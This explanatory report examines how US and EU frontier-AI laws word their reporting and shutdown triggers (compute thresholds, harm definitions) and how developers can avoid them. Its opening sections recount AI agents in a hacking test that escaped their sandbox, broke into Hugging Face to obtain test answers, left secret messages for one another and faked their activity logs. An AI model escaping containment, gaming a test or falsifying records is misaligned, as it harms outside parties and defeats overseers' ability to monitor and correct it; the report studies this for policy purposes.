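# Reporting and pause triggers for frontier AI: how the definitions are written and how they can be avoided

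## What a trigger consists of and which rules contain one

Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2023 lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written special rules for these companies. Many of the duties in those rules apply only when a defined condition, called a trigger, is met. The trigger might be a training run passing a certain size, a certain kind of accident, or the release of a new model. Once it is met, someone has to report, wait or stop. Much therefore depends on how the drafters worded the trigger, as California found in the summer of 2026.

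In July of that year, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that agents running on two models, one of them unreleased, exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its own agents were behind it.

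California already had a law for developers of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Since January 1, 2026, it has required them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists four kinds of incident. Three require harm that has happened: death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

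Under the remaining trigger, a developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, provided that the deception points to "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not arise in an evaluation meant to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think the deception is arguable. They doubt that the evaluation clause excuses OpenAI, because the test was meant to bring out hacking on a set task, not an attack on a real company. They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy and call the overall answer "far from clear". Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

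Snow spoke before METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported later that month that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so the deception condition now looks easier to meet than it did then. Catastrophic risk is still in dispute. One can argue that a break-in with modest damage is a long way from 50 deaths, but the agents also carried out unsupervised cyberattacks and escaped their developer's control, both of which the statute lists among the routes to catastrophe.

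The act's evaluation clause applies only to the deception category, and it excludes only evaluations meant to provoke deception. This clause is also easy to misread, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the act as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

### The six elements

A trigger has six elements: the developer, the model, the event, what the developer must know, how long it has to act, and the consequence. A gap in any one of them can leave a case uncovered. SB 53 contains all six and is a good example, partly because they do not fit together perfectly.

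Every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, must report incidents to the state. Only a "large" frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, has heavier duties such as publishing a safety framework. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no civil penalty under the act.

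The statute defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It encourages reports about models below that threshold but does not require them, even when the incident is the same.

The event may be something that goes wrong or something the developer chooses to do. For instance, a developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report no later than the release. A single law can also define the same term differently in different sections. The whistleblower section of SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the reporting section does, and includes theft of a model's weights even if the theft damages only property.

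The word "discovering" makes the trigger depend on what the developer knows. The deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident, but the act's list of definitions has no entry for discovery. This gap could matter a good deal. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. If the breach had been reportable, these two accounts would give different deadlines.

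The time allowed is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would instead put the duty on outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also floated a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

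A trigger also has a consequence, which is light under SB 53. The developer must file a report that gives the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies, so the developer has to make the legal judgement itself before the state sees anything. The public has no right to the report under the state's records law. A large developer that fails to file risks a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek.

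The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, has far heavier consequences. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Other laws can still apply to a company when a trigger isn't met. The caption of California's suit against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

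### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule in this sense is a precise line that the drafters fix in advance, like a speed limit. A standard is a general description that someone must apply to each case, like the duty to drive with care. The figures of 10^26 operations, $500 million and 15 days are rules, while "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a standard. Most triggers mix the two. SB 53, for example, uses rules for the developer and the model but a standard for its deception category.

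Either form can catch harmless cases or miss dangerous ones. A rule makes these errors because its number is only a proxy for what the drafters care about. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, he objected that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". In its findings for SB 53, the legislature raised the opposite concern, about burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises governments to keep revising the numbers and, if necessary, to replace the measure itself.

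Standards can follow a law's purpose more closely, but only if whoever applies them has the facts. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the deception category is that often nobody can tell whether an incident shows greater danger to the public without the information a report would supply. Two developers with the same facts could also reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify, all of which favour rules. The review does not cover "critical safety incident", the definition on which the Hugging Face case depended, and the act gives no agency a general power to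 widen it. In September 2026, however, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

How much each error matters depends on what the trigger leads to. A needless report takes some staff time, while a needless shutdown could deprive a company of its main product. Arnold and Llerena want broad triggers for light reports and narrow ones for onerous duties. Existing texts do not follow this pattern. SB 53 uses the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion to help determine whether a company owes a short confidential report, and Anthropic's draft would use the same figures to help determine whether a federal judge may halt a model.

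California deliberately narrowed which incidents SB 53 covers. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, one amendment limited certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". The Office of Emergency Services defends the outcome, telling Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a good reason to leave out a stolen laptop, but a weaker reason to leave out an attack by hundreds of agents that had escaped their developer's own test.

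### What counts as evasion

Evasion, in the broad sense, is any way a developer escapes a duty in the kind of case the rule was written for. The term covers very different kinds of conduct.

In unlawful concealment, the developer knows that the condition holds and hides it. In lawful avoidance, the developer arranges its affairs so that the condition never holds, for instance by ending a training run just below the threshold. In an honest narrow reading, the developer interprets ambiguous words in good faith and concludes that it has no obligation. Penalties and whistleblowers help against concealment. Lawmakers can address avoidance with an anti-avoidance rule, which disregards arrangements made to escape a trigger. Neither approach does much about narrow readings, which require clearer wording.

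The public evidence suggests that the Hugging Face case involved a narrow reading of the law, which may not count as evasion. OpenAI disclosed its own role, the responsible agency agreed that no duty arose, and the company has since asked California for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

It is debatable whether SB 53 was written for such a case. One of its findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", which suggests models already on the market. But another refers to "ongoing and emerging risks", and the reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. On that account, the state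 would want to hear about an escape from a test.

Outsiders have trouble telling the three kinds of conduct apart. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports at the Office of Emergency Services could mean that nothing happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that somebody broke the law. Mission Local also describes a May 2026 incident in which agents tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website. The incident was not disclosed until Reuters reported it in September. Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover that incident either. If so, the law did not require anyone to report it.

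Five routes account for most of what critics fear:

- Staying below the line. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* relays the concern that companies will train just under 10^26 operations or structure their business to avoid the $500 million mark. This is a prediction, and Brookings cites no instance of it.
- Splitting one training run or one company into parts that each fall short. SB 53 anticipates this to some extent. It adds the computing power of later fine-tuning to that of the original run, and it adds the revenue of affiliates to that of the developer.
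- Relabelling. Under SB 53 a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party primarily for development or evaluation, so a generous preview under the name of an evaluation might escape the transparency report.
- Delaying the start of the clock, by investigating slowly or by not looking. Arnold and Llerena warn that where a duty arises only out of a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company gains by doing a poor one or none.
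- Using an exemption. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave) and to systems that operators offer to third parties. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not reach the event that prompted it.

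### The instruments and their status

Few of the texts in this debate are legally binding. The enacted ones are the EU AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) confirms that the New York and Illinois laws passed, and Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives their timetable. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so California's difficulty is likely to recur in New York and Illinois.

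| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Legal status, December 2026 | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | United States | Revoked in January 2025 | October 2023 |
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force; duties apply in stages | August 1, 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Law, in effect | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Law, not yet in effect | January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Law, enacted in 2026 | Audits begin in 2028 |
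| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Bill in House committee | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | United States | Bill in House committee | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | United States | Bill in committee | None |
| Great American AI Act | United States | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills | None |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | United States | Draft, reported in September 2026 | None |
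| Anthropic's draft bill | United States | Leaked private draft; revision promised | None |

The federal entries overlap. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page draft in June and later split it up, and its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic said in October that it would revise its own AI safety bill after safety advocates attacked it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's proposal of November 30 is an outline for legislation, not a bill. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, is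 voluntary.

Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants a vote before that date.

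## Triggers based on computing power, cost and revenue

Under most of the enacted laws above, a developer's duties depend first on the number of operations used to train a model, the cost of that training, or the company's revenue. Each is a proxy for how much harm a model could do.

There is a good practical case for using such proxies, because a developer knows the size of a training run before the model exists. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies estimate training compute in advance for budgeting, but nobody can evaluate a model until it is finished or count its users until it is on the market. A rule about handling training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied. The EU AI Act's drafters relied on the same fact, noting in the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* that training takes considerable planning and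 that developers allocate the computing power up front.

Size thresholds also exempt small developers. A university laboratory or a start-up with a modest budget cannot perform 10^26 operations, so it can tell without legal advice that a threshold set at that level does not apply to it.

Triggers based on computing power, cost or revenue also leave less room for dispute. After the Hugging Face breach, the dispute was over "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase whose meaning can't be settled by calculation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. But it accepts that proxies such as compute, revenue or spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, and suggests that this helps explain why regulators use them. The European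 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a similar view on deciding which models are "general-purpose", concluding that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily.

### Where the lines are

| Instrument | Training compute | Company test |
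|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations | None for developers; a separate line for large computing clusters |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None |
| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |

According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest category, "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. The EU figure works differently from the American ones because training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

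The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The provider has to make this case itself, and if the Commission finds the arguments not well enough supported, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

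California offers no such route. SB 53 classifies models as frontier models solely by whether their training used more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous they are. The advantage is that nobody has to judge whether a model is dangerous.

Executive Order 14110 also had a trigger based on training capacity. It required reports from operators of clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast internal networks (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

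Some drafters have preferred thresholds set in money. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, but later amendments replaced this with California's revenue figure. The AI Kill Switch Act has one test of training cost and another of revenue. A cost threshold is easy to explain to a legislator, but it is less stable than a count of operations. Chips get cheaper, so the same training run can fall below a fixed sum a few years later. One developer may also rent its chips at the list price while another owns them. Bommasani and colleagues consider cost hard to calibrate across developers for reasons like these.

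### A worked example

For most language models, a simple approximation gives the compute of the main training run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

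Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but the model would not be a frontier model under SB 53. The developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens to cross California's threshold with a model of this size.

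For "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same text. It would fall below both thresholds despite having two and a half times as many parameters in total.

### What goes into the total

The example covers only pre-training, the long initial run on large amounts of text, but developers now do much more than that. Brundage and colleagues use pre-training compute as their example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successes, has become relatively more important.

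SB 53 deals with this quite well. In AGORA's copy of the act, the count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The developer in the example would cross California's threshold if it used another 6.4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, nearly twice what it used for pre-training. It would therefore have to keep a running total for as long as it kept improving the model.

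Computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, is harder to count. The EU count covers all computing that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, including the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. SB 53's list does not mention data generation. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion tokens, using two operations per parameter for each token, it would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 11 per cent of its own pre-training. But developers discard much of what their models write and may use the rest to train several others, so someone has to decide how much of that computing to assign to each model.

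The two laws differ most on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model teaches an 8-billion-parameter student, which also trains on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes only 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the provider must also count the FLOP used to create the original model, according to a discussion of which models are general-purpose on Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog. If the same rule applies to the systemic-risk threshold, the student's total is more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

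California's SB 53 is less clear. It counts the computing power used for the original training run and for the modifications that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". One can argue that a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers is a new model, not a modification of the teacher. Its training would then use less than 1 per cent of California's computing threshold, even if the teacher were a frontier model. Students are usually weaker than their teachers, so this gap in the law may matter less than the percentage suggests, but they are also cheaper to run in large numbers.

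Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another's model counts as a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes. For the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could therefore use more than the 10^25 FLOP that triggers the presumption for an entire model and still not count as a provider. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier of this model would face a lower limit if it did not know the original compute.

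A good reason to set the threshold high is that many small firms adapt existing models, and few of them could carry out a systemic-risk assessment. But for now the rule may cover nobody. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the Commission's AI Office knew of no existing modification that would bring a modifier within the systemic-risk duties when it consulted on the draft in 2025, and it described the threshold as "forward-looking". Small modifications can also be dangerous, since modest fine-tuning can remove safeguards that the original developer trained into the model.

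SB 53 has no one-third rule and, read literally, could leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The company has used only a fifth of that amount, and the original developer also stayed below it. A court might well reject this reading because it would defeat the purpose of counting earlier training, but the text allows it.

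All of these counts also rely on what the developer reports. Ansari's paper on hardware found no independent technical check on reported training compute in the EU, the United States or Britain. Cloud companies already hold billing records that would reveal large training runs on their machines, but these records do not cover companies that train in their own data centres. When customers cooperate, software can distinguish AI training from other work with about 95 per cent accuracy. It performs worse when a run is spread across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise the work.

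### Capability that training compute does not measure

Better record-keeping cannot close every loophole. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises an analysis by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, which describes four ways to obtain a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold.

- Fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists. Both the EU and California count the added computing power, but well-chosen examples can teach a model a good deal for very little compute, so the total hardly moves.
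- Reusing components of existing models, which saves the cost of training them again. Whether the earlier training counts depends on the same wording that decides the distillation case.
- Expanding a model. The developer trains a small model, adds parameters, and continues from what the small one has learned. Complete records do not help here, because the total really is lower than it would be for a large model trained from scratch.
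- Spending more on inference, the computing that a model uses each time it runs. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

These are also ordinary engineering methods that developers use to save money whether or not a law exists, so a threshold can miss a capable model without any attempt at evasion. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor, because OpenAI had shifted its effort from pre-training to later stages such as reinforcement learning. If so, a threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker model. Under SB 53 this would matter even for a developer as large as OpenAI, because the duty to report incidents covers only its frontier models.

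Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, with GPT-6 again using more compute. Its estimate shows that training compute can rank two neighbouring models in the wrong order. That is a serious defect in a precise threshold, but it does not imply that a model trained with a thousandth of the compute is likely to match either of them.

Inference is a harder problem because none of these thresholds counts the computing power it uses. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are only illustrative, but if the real ratio were close to this, a developer could match the capabilities of a model at California's threshold with a hundredth of the training compute.

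Adding inference to the total would not work well. The 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so it would have to write about 45 trillion tokens before its inference matched its pre-training. A popular product might do so while answering harmless questions, but a single dangerous task might need only a tiny fraction of that. The total would therefore reflect a model's popularity more than its danger. Training compute also stays the same when hundreds of agents run on one model. To cover this, a lawmaker would have to look at how much computing power a developer devotes to one task, or test the model with generous amounts of it.

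### Moving the line, going around it, or regulating the company

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the numbers may need to change. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to account for better algorithms or hardware. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the state's threshold.

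Either body would first have to decide what the threshold is for. According to Ansari's hardware paper, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold that covers only today's leaders will soon cover many of their followers. A regulator that wants to track the frontier should therefore keep raising it. Erben and colleagues, whom the paper cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. But algorithms are also improving, so a given capability takes less compute each year. If the regulator is worried about that capability wherever it appears, it should keep lowering the threshold.

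The annual review in SB 53 focuses on the frontier. But in the act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require another law. Adjusting the threshold each year cannot address both concerns.

The EU's second defence is designation. The Commission may place a model in the systemic-risk category whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include benchmark performance and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Designation can in principle counter all four of Pistillo and Villalobos's techniques, because the Commission can look at what a model does instead of how the developer built it. The Commission can also designate a model if the provider should have notified it about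 the model but did not. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment, but only after at least six months and with new reasons.

Designation lacks some of the advantages of a numerical threshold. The developer may not know its status in advance, and the Commission has to learn of the model before it can act. The Commission would find it hardest to spot a capable model that was trained with modest compute and kept for the company's own use. SB 53 includes no power to designate models, so in California a model below the threshold stays outside the definition until the legislature changes it.

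The alternative is to regulate the company instead of the model. A covered developer would then have duties for everything it built, including both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, however it divided its computing between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. Avoidance would also be harder, because a developer can end a training run early more easily than it can shrink its business.

SB 53 only partly takes this approach, because its $500 million revenue threshold applies in addition to the compute test. The threshold is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so the heavier duties may not apply to a fast-growing company until months after its revenue passes $500 million. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model but sold nothing could also fall below the threshold, because investment is not revenue. The act includes the revenue of affiliates,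 but it defines them by control, so a wealthy investor with a minority stake might not count.

Bommasani and colleagues, writing before SB 53 passed, advised against generic tests of company size. They cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as evidence that a small organisation can produce an influential and potentially risky model, and warn that size tests could cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California also requires frontier-scale compute, which excludes those companies but does not solve the problem of small developers. Total spending on AI research, or on computing across all models, would be a better guide than revenue. But accountants would then have to decide which spending counts as AI, and size thresholds are attractive partly because they avoid such disputes.

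### Are the lines too narrow, or simply arbitrary?

Critics fault compute thresholds for covering both too little and too much. Sara Hooker, as Ansari reports in *Beyond Training*, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not consistently rise with compute, so no threshold would be right. Brundage and colleagues raise the case of a specialised system, trained on particular kinds of data, that does poorly on general benchmarks but is dangerous in one area. SB 53 would probably miss such a system even above 10^26 operations, because it covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. Erben and colleagues' proposal implies that Europe's threshold now covers too much.

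The way the Commission chose its lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, gives some support to the charge of arbitrariness. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares a working paper, which suggested about 10^22 FLOP, with the final guidelines, which set the threshold at 10^23. The Commission explained that it no longer considered some of its earlier reference models representative, because they came from academics and non-profit groups and had served only for research. The change was reasonable, but it shows that the choice of reference models can move the threshold by a factor of ten.

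Still, an arbitrary threshold can be better than none, as with speed limits, and it should be judged by how the law handles the cases it gets wrong. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP only as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took ten times as much compute, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that if lawmakers use training compute at all, it may work best as a cheap initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look. The EU's 10^25 threshold comes close to this, because the provider can contest the result and the Commission can add models that the threshold misses. In California and New York, the compute threshold is part of the definition itself, so the number decides whether a model qualifies.

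## Triggers based on severe harm

Training compute determines which models a law covers, but in the United States severe harm, or the risk of it, often determines whether a developer must report or stop. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that every current US bill defines catastrophic risk by high casualties or large economic loss, typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union also counts societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

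### Why set the bar so high?

Supporters of these triggers think governments should step in only when a danger is both grave and specific. One of their worries is false alarms. AI systems constantly misbehave in small ways, and developers deliberately provoke misbehaviour during testing. A law that required developers to report every such episode would take up engineers' time and could make an important report easy to miss.

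Supporters also fear that an official with broad discretion could use it against a company that had annoyed the president. Anthropic has some reason to worry. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, finds Anthropic's draft bill too weak but accepts part of this argument. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock says that someone who takes safety seriously might still want narrower emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use such powers responsibly.

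Shared figures also simplify compliance, because a developer that has assessed its models against California's definition of a catastrophe can reuse the work elsewhere. But the figures have no special authority. The threshold in SB 53 was still more than 100 deaths in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and had dropped to 50 by September, according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025).

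### How SB 53 defines a catastrophe

SB 53's reporting duty depends on two definitions, one of which contains the other. In the copy of the act on Counsel Stack, a legal database, "catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. That work includes the model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model that never leaves the company can still pose a catastrophic risk.

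Property includes intangible property, so a purely digital attack could in principle reach the $1 billion threshold. But according to the committee's September analysis, a loss in equity value does not count. A cyberattack that cost $50 million to repair would therefore not qualify, even if the victim's market value fell by $2 billion.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

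- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something in the same unsupervised way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out some serious cases. If a model killed 60 hospital patients by miscalculating their doses, the act would probably not apply, because an honest error is neither murder nor assault. The second item's wording about human oversight would also exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal closely supervised the model throughout, however much damage followed.

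The act also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

The four categories of critical safety incident require different amounts of harm.

| What happens | Harm that the act requires |
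|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or removes a model's weights without authority | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, which can be to property alone |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

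The figures of 50 people and $1 billion apply only to the second and fourth rows. For stolen weights or loss of control, even a minor injury to one person is enough. Oddly, a developer would therefore have to report an escaped model that caused one broken arm, but might not have to report one that shut down a thousand companies for a day without hurting anyone.

The second row is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously hurt, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. On a broad reading, it materialises when the dangerous event begins, such as an escape that could foreseeably kill hundreds, and any harm that follows is reportable. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the act defines the risk by those losses. Under that reading, a developer would owe a report in this category only after a disaster the public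 would already know about.

### The test in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, uses similar language to define when the government could block a model, which is a much heavier consequence. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. Its central term, "enumerated risk", means a risk that a single incident will do harm on the scale of SB 53's figures through a cyberattack, the creation or release of a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control. The government could block a model only if the risk was also foreseeable and imminent, and only by persuading a federal judge.

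The causes of harm listed in press accounts of the draft are narrower than those in California's law. They do not include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or extortion and theft by an AI acting without human supervision. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, complained that the draft was weaker than some state laws in the types of risk it covered.

The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's own proposal from four months earlier. In June, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A risk can be significant without being imminent. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also listed four categories of risk, and the fourth, the automation of AI research, is missing from the reported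 test for blocking a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said this automation could amplify the other three risks. Perhaps the drafters thought it dangerous only through its effects on the others, but by the time those effects are imminent there may be little time left to act.

The draft also requires a report when a model "breaks containment and gains access to outside systems", according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He mentions no minimum harm for this requirement in his statement defending the draft, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. So the high threshold for halting a model does not apply to every report.

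### Broad and narrow readings

What both texts cover depends on a few ordinary words. SB 53 defines none of the following phrases, and careful lawyers could read each one quite differently.

"Foreseeable" could refer to the general kind of harm. The act lists the kinds it covers, so nearly every frontier model would qualify on this reading. On a narrower reading, the developer must have been able to predict how this particular model would cause the harm. The difference between the two readings should shrink as incidents accumulate. Since July 2026, for example, no developer can plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen a model attacking real companies during a hacking test.

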